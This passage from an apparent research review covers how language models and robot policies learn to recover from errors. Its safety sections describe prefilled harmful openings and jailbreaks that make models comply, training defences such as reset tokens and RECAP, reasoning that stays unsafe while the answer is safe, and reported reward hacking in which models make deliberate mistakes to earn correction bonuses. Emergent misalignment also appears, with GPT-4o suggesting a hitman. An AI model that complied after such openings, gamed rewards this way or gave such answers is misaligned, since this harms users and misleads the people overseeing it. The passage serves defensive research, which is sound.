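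These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and Amjith, whose ordinary training did not improve recovery. The kind of error may explain the difference. Reasoning about another problem is easy to recognize as irrelevant, whereas the opening of a model's own wrong answer looks plausible to that model. The models also differed, and Li and Goyal deliberately started from ones that recovered poorly.

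Kim and colleagues' comparison of wrong beginnings with new medium-difficulty problems remains the best attempt to separate the effect of learning to recover from the effect of harder practice. Both kinds of training produced nearly the same test scores, which suggests that harder practice can account for most of the gain on ordinary tests. Only the wrong beginnings made the model more resistant to its own errors. Recovery thus appears to be a real but separate effect that adds little to the scores researchers usually report.

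During training, the 4-billion-parameter DenoiseRL model generated an average of 1,843 tokens per response, compared with 974 under ordinary GRPO. Some of its advantage may also come from more reasoning, whether or not that reasoning repairs an error.

### Where the method stops working

The method needs a reliable way to check answers, which exists for mathematics and much programming but not for most writing or advice. Checking the final answer also doesn't show whether the model found the faulty step or ignored the prefix and started again. In the school example, the model repeated the whole calculation. Starting again works for a short problem, but it takes a lot of computation in a long task and may be impossible after an action that can't be undone.

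A prefix can also be too long for the model to recover from. In Kim and colleagues' tests, every model's accuracy fell as the wrong prefix grew longer. If all the attempts in a group fail, the learning signal disappears, just as it does when they all succeed. The controller in DenoiseRL shortens prefixes that are too difficult and never gives the model more than half of a wrong solution.

Finding suitable prefixes takes work as well. Kim and colleagues generated 3.32 billion tokens to find the rare failures and another 1.94 billion to choose where to cut them, though they estimate that simpler procedures would need 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion. For a model that acts on a computer, the program also has to restore the machine to its state at the end of the prefix. Tian and colleagues could do this exactly for only 219 of 640 prefixes.

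The gains in mathematics were modest, roughly 2 to 4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest gains came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where Xu and colleagues used a weaker model's actions as the wrong beginning. Success rose from 80.7% to 96.3% in familiar environments and from 79.9% to 88.1% in new ones. A wrong action in ALFWorld changes the situation, so the model can't disregard it as it can a wrong line of algebra.

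Kim, Xu and Amjith trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They expect their method to matter most for the strongest models, which have the fewest unsolved problems left to practise on, but they have not tested it at that scale.

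## Teaching models to turn back from an unsafe opening

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the refusal may depend on the first few words of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If an answer begins differently, the model may comply. A different opening can occur by chance, because models choose their words partly at random, or a user can supply one, which some services allow.

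Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It can arise because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(first word) × p(rest | first word).

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first word. Suppose the first word has a probability of 0.001 and the rest is certain to follow it. The model then gives the harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts, but it does so every time someone else supplies the first word.

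When the researchers began Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with 10 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 51.5% of the time. Starting with a refusal had the opposite effect. A version of Llama 2 without safety training complied with 68.6% of harmful requests, but with only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

A model's failure to turn back from an unsafe opening is another case of covariate shift. People who write example answers don't refuse halfway through a harmful one, and once a model has learned to refuse immediately, it rarely produces a harmful opening during reinforcement learning, so it gets little practice at recovering. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to the model's tendency to continue consistently with the text so far.

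The model may still detect the harm. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), signs of harm in a model's internal state grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are clear only when a program inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Ye and colleagues' probe likewise found signs of errors that the model did not act on.

### Refusing partway through an answer

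Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss was

L = −α · E[log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] − (1 − α) · E[log p(y | x′)],

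with α = 0.2. The second term covers harmless requests x′, where y is the original model's own answer, and is there to preserve the model's usefulness. The harmful tokens appear only as context, which amounts to a loss mask. The refusal starts abruptly, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and nothing in the example announces that the text before it was wrong.

The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers before and after this training.

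| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimised to defeat the refusal, added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Helpfulness fell slightly. On ordinary instructions, the new model won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% for the original. Safety improved most on the kind of opening used in training. The original model had not received the additional safety training, so some of the improvement on the other tests could come from the extra refusals alone. The new model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful answers.

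Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, can also extend refusals deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged version of this training with the standard one. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, and the model resisted harmful openings better.

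### Discarding the answer and starting again

If a model refuses partway through a harmful answer, the harmful part stays on the screen. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead taught models to produce a reset token. Software then deletes everything before the token, but the model can still read the deleted text while writing a new answer.

To make each example, a program cut an unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier labeled the remaining piece unsafe. The program then added the reset token and a safe answer. The first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, excluded the unsafe piece from the loss.

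This stage achieved little by itself. On harmful requests, Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2% of the time and gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a model trained without resets. Yet when the researchers inserted an unsafe opening, the same model reset 66.7% of the time. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between injected and natural errors in arithmetic.

The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its loss is

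L = −log σ( β [ log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] ),

where p₀ is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Zhang, Chi and colleagues used two kinds of pair:

- An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer is better than the complete unsafe answer.
- A complete safe answer is better than a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

Both answers in each pair begin with the same opening u. If a is u followed by s, and b is u followed by t, then log p(a) − log p(b) = log p(s | u) − log p(t | u). The probability of the opening cancels, so training the model to prefer an answer with an unsafe opening does not directly reward it for producing that opening.

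After DPO, Llama-3-8B reset on 49.9% of 1,033 harmful requests and gave unsafe answers to 1.5%. A model trained on the same data without resets gave unsafe answers to 5.2%. Gemma-2-2B gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the requests with resets and 10.8% without. On MT-Bench, a 10-point test of general helpfulness, Llama scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without, and Gemma scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without.

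Resets also slow responses. On the harmful requests, users would have waited about a second longer for the first word of the final response, and useful output per second fell by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

Later methods aim to discard less of the response. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset is wasteful when one sentence in several pages is toxic, and lets the model go back to any point and replace the faulty part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and indicates how far to go back. *SafeRI* (2026), which covers models that also take images, removes everything from the first clearly risky token onward in the training example. The model learns to continue from there with a short statement that it should stop, followed by a safe answer.

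### Correcting the reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so their reasoning can have a bad opening too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started several models with 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Starting the small model with reasoning from that larger model raised its share of safe answers from 14.0% to 51.1%. The models seemed to follow whatever reasoning they were given.

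Their training method, RECAP, applies reinforcement learning from wrong beginnings to both harmful and harmless requests:

1. For harmful requests, take the first 500 words of unsafe reasoning from a weakly safety-trained model. A classifier helps to select reasoning that really is unsafe.
2. For harmless requests, take reasoning from a model that has been made too cautious and tends to refuse everything.
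3. Place these prefixes in half of the safety-related training examples, and leave the rest as they are.
4. Have the model continue 16 times and update it as in the mathematics experiments, rewarding only the final answer and leaving out the prefix.

In one harmless example, the user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The prefix says the question is unsafe and the model should refuse. To earn the reward, the model has to contradict the prefix and explain how to stop the program.

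The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without prefixes. The comparison models trained on the same requests with the same algorithm, DAPO, but without prefixes. WildJailbreak and Fortress test models with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, and XSTest measures how often a model helps with harmless requests that look dangerous.

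| Test | 8B model, untrained | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The same requests with unsafe openings | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Safe answers on WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Safe answers on Fortress | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
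| Helpful answers on XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Correct answers on MATH500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

RECAP also improved results on the two jailbreak tests, which contain no inserted reasoning, so the benefit extends beyond the situation used in training. The effect on over-refusal is less consistent. RECAP avoided a large drop in helpfulness on XSTest for the smaller model but made no difference for the larger one. In mathematics, it matched or slightly exceeded DAPO, and Peng and colleagues don't claim to know why. They describe the models' outputs as comparable in length, which is true for most of the tests, but on direct harmful requests the 14-billion-parameter model wrote about 50% more with RECAP.

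In further experiments, they left out the mathematics problems, placed prefixes only on harmful requests, and varied the share of those requests that received one:

| Share with prefixes | Safe answers after unsafe openings | Safe answers on WildJailbreak | Helpful answers on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
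| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

Inserting unsafe openings into 25% of the training examples was enough to teach the model most of the recovery from such openings, but results on WildJailbreak improved only with larger shares. Peng and colleagues suggest that at 100%, the model never practises starting safe reasoning by itself.

Longer prefixes improved safety up to a point. Safety on WildJailbreak rose from 73.9% with 100-word prefixes to 83.7% with 500-word prefixes, then fell to 80.6% at 700 words. Helpfulness on XSTest stayed between 91% and 92.4% up to 500 words, but fell to 86.8% at 700.

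In a separate comparison, models trained with prefixes of safe reasoning gave safe answers to only 33.9% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 63.4% for models trained without prefixes and 89.5% for models trained with unsafe prefixes. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, so it learns little about producing safe reasoning itself. In Xu and colleagues' work on mathematics, training with correct prefixes also did worse than training without prefixes, though by a much smaller margin.

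### When the answer recovers but the reasoning does not

As in mathematics, a model can earn the reward without correcting its reasoning. In one test, Peng and colleagues replaced all the reasoning with unsafe text, so the model had to answer immediately. The smaller RECAP model still answered 98.1% of the requests safely, compared with 70.3% for DAPO. This is a useful defence, but the model was disregarding the reasoning here, since it had no chance to repair it.

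*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and its answer differ in safety. Reasoning counted as safe if it contained nothing harmful, or if a sentence recognised the harm and turned away from it. On direct harmful requests, reasoning and answer differed in 5.8% of Gemma 4's outputs. With unsafe openings they differed in 37.4%, even though 97.4% of the answers were safe. The paper calls this mismatch deceptive, but the measure doesn't detect whether the model intends to mislead. The mismatch matters because the reasoning may contain the harmful information.

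These models had not been trained with RECAP, but Zhou and colleagues argue that RECAP leaves the problem largely unsolved because it gives no direct feedback on the reasoning. Their method, SARA, keeps unsafe prefixes in half of the training data but also rewards reasoning that recognises the harm. They report that it makes mismatches much less common, with and without inserted openings, while preserving helpfulness.

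### Openings unlike those in training

The training method affects which attacks a model can recover from. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models trained by Zhang, Chi and colleagues often reset after inserted openings, but they reset at most 7% of the time under three other kinds of attack. DPO extended resetting to those attacks. The models improved least against long prompts written in the style of human-made jailbreaks, which still succeeded 37% of the time with Llama and 60% with Gemma. The researchers suggest that these prompts were too different from the training data.

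When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RECAP, prefixes from a Llama model worked about as well as prefixes from a Qwen model. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on five attacks that were not in its training, including harmful requests disguised as programming tasks. The model gave safe answers 79% to 88% of the time after RECAP training, compared with 52% to 71% after DAPO training.

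RECAP did less well in an independent test by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-ReSET and trained their own RECAP models for comparison. RECAP helped two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but not Qwen3-8B, which gave safe answers to 80.2% of WildJailbreak prompts with RECAP and 82.8% with DAPO. Their training data and rewards differed from the original, and they may have tuned RECAP less carefully than their own method. They used a reward of 0 or 1, while Peng and colleagues used a graded safety score and found that it worked better. But even with the simpler reward, RECAP had improved on DAPO by about 9 points in the original experiments.

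Self-ReSET collects prefixes by having a second model check the reasoning token by token. A program then cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores the resulting prefix. New failures replace the oldest ones. Self-ReSET raised Qwen3-8B's score on WildJailbreak to 95.1%.

The hardest test used reasoning in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually and seems less serious than it is. The table shows the share of safe answers.

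| Training | 7B Qwen model | 8B Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| DAPO | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| RECAP | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5% | 37.0% |

RECAP's near-perfect recovery from blatantly unsafe openings did not carry over to subtle ones in this experiment. Self-ReSET did much better, but still failed in most cases.

Models may fail to recover mainly because they don't detect that their reasoning is unsafe. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a separate model monitors the reasoning and inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" when it detects a problem. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough to produce a safe answer, without further training. The models could evidently correct their reasoning once the monitor flagged a problem, much as the robot policies in CARE did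 better with a monitor.

### Whether a way back encourages bad beginnings

A model that can retract an unsafe opening has less incentive to avoid one. Ordinary preference training discourages unsafe openings because it compares a safe answer with an unsafe one from the first word. The reset pairs do not discourage them, because both responses in a pair share the same opening and its probability cancels. RECAP also leaves the prefix out of its updates, and it does not penalize an unsafe start if the final answer is safe.

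Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that many of Llama's resets were unnecessary. The model reset on about half of the harmful requests, although the version without resets gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. In one example, the model declined to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and declined again. The training pairs help to explain this, because they penalise a reset that leads to an unsafe answer but not one that replaces one safe answer with another.

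For a better test, the researchers lowered the reset token's score by 20, which divides its odds at each step by about 500 million. If the model relied on resets to recover from unsafe openings, this should have made it less safe than the version trained without them. Its rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, still below the other version's 5.2%. The training therefore seems to have made the model's first attempts safer, unless some resets were so probable that they occurred despite the penalty.

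The evidence on RECAP is less direct. On WildJailbreak, with no inserted reasoning, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for DAPO. When the test included unsafe openings, 68.9% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning. Peng and colleagues describe one disguised request where the model worked out what the user wanted before turning towards a refusal. This could reflect careful reading or a habit of starting to comply and stopping later. Comparing how often the reasoning becomes unsafe before the first reconsideration, with and without RECAP, would help distinguish these explanations.

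## When the model learns the mistakes instead

Every corrupted demonstration contains mistakes that the model should not adopt. The model can learn these mistakes along with the recovery, most simply when it is trained to copy them.

### Copying errors at the rate they occur

Language models and many robot policies train by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the recorded choices. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best fit gives each option a probability equal to its frequency in the data. If 5% of the recorded steps are wrong, a model that samples from these probabilities gets 5% of its steps wrong. A model trained on data from several experts learns the average of their choices, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that sampling from that average can't beat the best expert.

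Developers can change the outcome by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. A temperature of τ replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. In the limit as τ approaches 0, the model always picks the most probable option, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a step has ten options, two right and eight wrong, and half of the demonstrations choose a wrong one. If the demonstrations are spread evenly within each group, each right option has probability 0.25 and each wrong one 0.0625. Greedy decoding is then always right, even though sampling at temperature 1 is wrong half the time. But if all the wrong demonstrations choose the same option, that option has probability 0.5 and greedy decoding always picks it.

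| Temperature | Error rate, errors spread over eight options | Error rate, errors all on one option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 89% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding fails as soon as one wrong option attracts more than half of the errors, because its probability then exceeds 0.25.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model can outplay the people it learns from by training small language models on chess games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move is usually still more common than any single blunder. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers connect this to less diverse data.

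Random injected errors are therefore fairly safe to leave in the loss if the model decodes at a low temperature. This may be why masking made almost no difference for Ye and colleagues. Making injected errors realistic involves a tradeoff, because real errors tend to follow patterns, so a realistic set is more likely to make one wrong option more probable than the right ones.

Robot policies differ in how readily they copy noise. According to *Diffusion Stabilizer Policy for Automated Surgical Robot Manipulations* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a policy that learns a single average action can resist noise in the labels because the noise tends to cancel. A diffusion policy, which turns random numbers into an action through repeated small corrections, can represent several actions for the same situation. That helps when the expert has several good options, but it also allows the policy to reproduce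 the noisy actions. But averaging can't remove noise that pushes mostly one way, and even balanced noise in the labels badly hurt training in the HalfCheetah experiments.

### Targets that no longer fit the prefix

A model can also learn the wrong lesson when every word it trains on is correct. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to prepare models for their own errors without asking an expert for new labels. Their method works as follows:

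1. Before each prediction, flip a weighted coin.
2. With probability ε, show the model the previous word from the demonstration. Otherwise, show it a word that the model itself has produced.
3. In both cases, train the model to predict the next word of the original demonstration.
4. Start with ε near 1 and lower it during training.

On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Substituting random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, and always using the model's own words gave only 11.2. The method also contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition.

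The difficulty is in the third step, because the next word was chosen to follow the original word and may not fit the replacement. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out what this does to a sequence of two words. If the model has already learned how often each first word occurs, the best prediction for the second word under scheduled sampling is

Q(x₂ | x₁) = ε P(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − ε) P(x₂),

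where P is the true distribution and Q the model's. The second term ignores the first word altogether.

For example, suppose half of the captions are "black cat" and the other half "white dog". A good model always writes "cat" after "black". Under scheduled sampling with ε = 0.5, the model receives its own first word instead of the caption's half the time, and that word matches the caption only by chance. The best prediction after "black" is therefore "cat" with probability 0.75 and "dog" with probability 0.25. A quarter of the model's captions would be "black dog" or "white cat", which never occur in the data. With ε = 0, the two animals would be equally likely after either colour.

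Huszár concludes that the method pushes a model towards counting its position in the sequence and ignoring the words before it. He grants that such a model may recover from mistakes more often. But it recovers only because it ignores the mistakes, and it ignores correct words too.

His analysis describes the best possible fit with unlimited data, and he suggests that the captioning model's training may have stopped before reaching it. The input can also limit the harm. If a sentence has only one correct grammatical analysis, the recorded next symbol is right whatever the model wrote before. Bengio and colleagues also tested this kind of task, and their accuracy score rose from 86.5 to 88.1.

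DAgger avoids the problem because the expert looks at the learner's actual situation before naming an action. Similarly, anyone who edits a demonstration needs to make the later steps follow from the edited version. If a program changes a number in one line of a written solution but leaves the later lines alone, the model learns to write those lines without using the changed number. This is harmless if the question alone determines the later lines, but not if the model needs the earlier result.

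### Treating its own actions as evidence

An expert's actions reveal what the expert knows. If a driver brakes for no visible reason, the driver may have seen a child behind a parked car. A model trained to predict the driver learns to make that inference, but the inference is false when the model itself braked by mistake.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that has learned to predict the expert lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. But in its training data, the chosen box always held the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

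Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the identity of the best machine, a the machine chosen and o the result. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The correct calculation leaves out P(a | θ), because the model chose without knowing θ.

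Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That result is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as it is if machine 1 is. But the model also counts the choice itself as evidence, and the expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. Multiplying 1/3 by 6 gives 2, so after losing on machine 3, the model doubles its odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best. In one run, machine 1 was the best, but the model picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Two of the three runs shown settled on a wrong machine. With the correct calculation, all three runs favoured the best machine by the end.

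To prevent this, Ortega and colleagues let the model act, then train it on what an expert who knows θ would have done. DAgger collects labels in a similar way, but for a different reason. Its advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the model becomes able to match the expert exactly. Self-delusion, however, persists no matter how much data the model has, as long as the expert knows something the model can't observe.

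Injected errors may help here. When a program picks a wrong step at random, that step carries no information about the hidden facts. A model that trains on the corrections can learn that an earlier step may be worthless as evidence. In flawless demonstrations every earlier step is right, so the model has reason to trust whatever is in the prefix, including its own mistakes. That trust could be one cause of the repeated errors that Wu and colleagues observed. However, Ortega and colleagues expect little self-delusion when the visible information determines the answer, as the text of an arithmetic problem does in principle.

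In a simpler version of the problem, the policy infers nothing about hidden facts and just repeats its previous action, like the car that brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem and gives the example of a car that should drive off when a red light turns green. If the expert waits for 50 time steps and then drives for 50, repeating the expert's previous action is right at 98 of the 99 steps that have one. But a policy that learned to do this would never drive off, because its own previous action would always be to wait. This is why giving a policy more history can improve its predictions on held-out demonstrations while making it perform worse in use.

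Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated control tasks. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and on Humanoid the prediction error was about 38 times smaller. The policies with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some Half-Cheetah policies never started moving.

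One remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to learn features that make this prediction difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. It pushes the policy to discard only the extra information about the previous action that makes copying easy.

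Noise during recording should weaken the copycat shortcut too, because the expert has to change its actions more often to counter the disturbances. But if the labels include the noise and each disturbance lasts several steps, repeating the previous action also predicts the disturbance well.

### How "err, then fix" becomes a habit

Without a mask, training teaches the model to write the error as well as the correction. The later correction doesn't discourage the error, because the model predicts the error using only the text before it.

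Whether learning the mistakes matters depends on which errors the model can fix. Suppose a model gets 2% of its steps wrong and can't correct those errors. It then trains on solutions in which a fifth of the steps begin with an injected error and its correction, with no loss mask on the errors. If it copies these errors at the same rate and fixes 95% of them, an additional 1% of its steps end up wrong (0.2 × 0.05). Its failure rate per step rises from 2% to 3%, and its chance of completing ten steps correctly falls from 82% to 74%, even though its answers contain many successful corrections.

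Reinforcement learning can create the same habit without any copied text. GRPO normally gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt succeeds after a mistake and a repair, training can make the mistake more likely too. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains small models to analyse satellite data by writing Python code, warns that this can teach a model to make errors deliberately. Training can also discourage the repair if the successful attempt was slower than the others in its group, because its advantage is then negative.

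The method addresses this by changing the advantage in successful attempts. It sets positive advantages to zero on turns that caused an error, and negative advantages to zero on the turns that led to success after the last error. The reward also subtracts 0.25 for each error, compared with 10 for completing the task. With fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 65.9% when it had to plan the work by itself. This result reflects the whole system, and much of the gain may come from its other rewards for partial progress.

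A reward for improvement gives the model a more direct incentive to make mistakes. Under SCoRe's bonus, two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. If training credits the first attempt with the whole total, a deliberate mistake that is then corrected earns more whenever α is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues' model did not do this, since its first attempts became more accurate. But *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which also rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer, reports that the exploit occurred during the project. The paper therefore checks that first answers don't get worse, and in the reported runs they did not.

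### What a loss mask can and cannot prevent

For models that act over many turns, a mask can cover a whole failed turn. In its fine-tuning stage, *RS-Claw-Evolution* excludes the code that caused an error from the loss but keeps the code and the error message in the context, so the model learns what to do next. *SWE-Lego* (2026) applies the same idea to fixing software bugs and reports a gain of more than 2 points from masking. It does not mask errors that appear when the model reproduces a bug or runs tests, because those failures are often intended.

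Both systems find mistakes largely through explicit error signals from the computer. If a command changes the wrong file without triggering an error, the model is still trained to imitate it. Written reasoning usually produces no error messages, so someone has to know which step is wrong before a program can mask it.

Masking also doesn't discourage errors that the model already tends to make. Training still affects how the model processes the wrong text, because the model conditions on that text when it predicts the correction. Masking can't fix a target that doesn't fit the prefix, as in scheduled sampling, or prevent the model from relying on and repeating what the prefix contains.

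If every training example contains an error, a model may learn to revise correct answers as well as to make the errors itself. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses both risks. Each example has a first answer, a critique and, if necessary, a revision. A wrong first answer stays in the context but is masked from the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce it. When the first answer is right, the example ends after the critique, which teaches the model to stop without revising.

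In robotics, *CroSTAta* (Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues, 2025) similarly kept failures in the policy's input. It gave a simulated expert false object positions, so that the expert missed a grasp or hit something, then restored the correct positions and let the expert recover. The policy received the current time step and up to 15 earlier ones, including the failure, but the steps during which the expert was misled did not count in the loss.

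In preliminary tests, these demonstrations gave better results than successful ones alone, across several kinds of policy. The researchers also designed a network that compares the current state with earlier ones to decide which parts of the history matter. On a peg-insertion task, this network succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a standard transformer. Both networks trained on the same masked data, so the difference reflects the network's design, not the value of masking. The standard transformer sometimes did worse with the full history than with none, much as the copycat problem would predict.

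### Filtering out mistakes, and recoveries with them

Another option is to discard the bad actions. Ho and colleagues first trained a diffusion policy for a surgical robot on clean demonstrations only. They then added flawed demonstrations and had the policy predict the action for each recorded situation. If the recorded action differed too much from the prediction, they left it out of that training step. The policy kept learning, so this filtering could improve.

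In simulation, they added random noise to some of the recorded actions in six tasks. Averaged over three kinds of noise, the success rate was 61% without the filter and 80% with it. They also staged whole flawed attempts, including failed grasps, poor routes and deliveries to the wrong place. With these, the filter raised the average success rate from 51% to 64%.

Some of those attempts contained a recovery, because the robot missed the object and then picked it up on a second try. The filter had mixed effects on this data:

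| Task with a missed first grasp | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle | 58% | 79% |
| Moving a peg between two arms | 49% | 57% |
| Moving a peg with one arm | 83% | 61% |
| Retrieving gauze | 65% | 39% |

Ho and colleagues suggest that a strict filter can throw away valid recoveries and leave too little data. A policy trained only on clean demonstrations has no example of a second grasp, so a good recovery can look as unusual to it as a mistake. The problem was worst when clean data was scarce. With 15 clean demonstrations and 35 flawed ones, the filter lowered average success from 56% to 49%.

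### How far uncorrected errors spread

Some errors will get past any mask or filter, and others will have no correction after them. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) measured how much such errors harm OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on grade-school mathematics. They identified six common types of mistake in the model's own work, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step. A program put one of these into the first or last equation of a solution and carried the wrong number through to the end.

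They varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100%. They also tried pairing wrong reasoning with the right final answer, and right reasoning with a wrong one. Including one clean set for comparison, this made 361 training sets. Accuracy here means that at least one of two attempts was right.

After fine-tuning, accuracy was 43.6% with clean data and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. The worst training set reduced it to almost zero. Accuracy fell more slowly when the errors replaced a number with a random one between 1 and 1,000 than with the other error types. This fits the copying example, because random numbers spread the errors over many options, while swapping addition for subtraction always produces the same wrong step.

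The researchers then trained each model further with GRPO on the original, uncorrupted problems. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, so a model's accuracy after fine-tuning barely predicted its accuracy after reinforcement learning. The worst corrupted starting point ended only 1.8 points below the clean one.

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason. As evidence, they report that the model reached 69.3% after GRPO when it was first fine-tuned on eight short, wrong additions, such as 655 + 115 = 26, compared with 60.7% when it started from clean solutions and 35% without any fine-tuning.

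The recovery is impressive, but some of the damage may have been shallow, because the most harmful corruption changed only the final answer and left the reasoning intact. A model could therefore score badly while still reasoning correctly. The repair also depended on thousands of problems with checkable answers. The experiment shows that a model can unlearn copied errors, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to recover from errors, because the corrupted solutions contained no corrections.

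Bad examples can also affect behavior far from the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with none for the original model and about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone tired of their husband. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

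The effect varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it less consistent across open models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in all four models it tested, including the more recent Qwen3.5.

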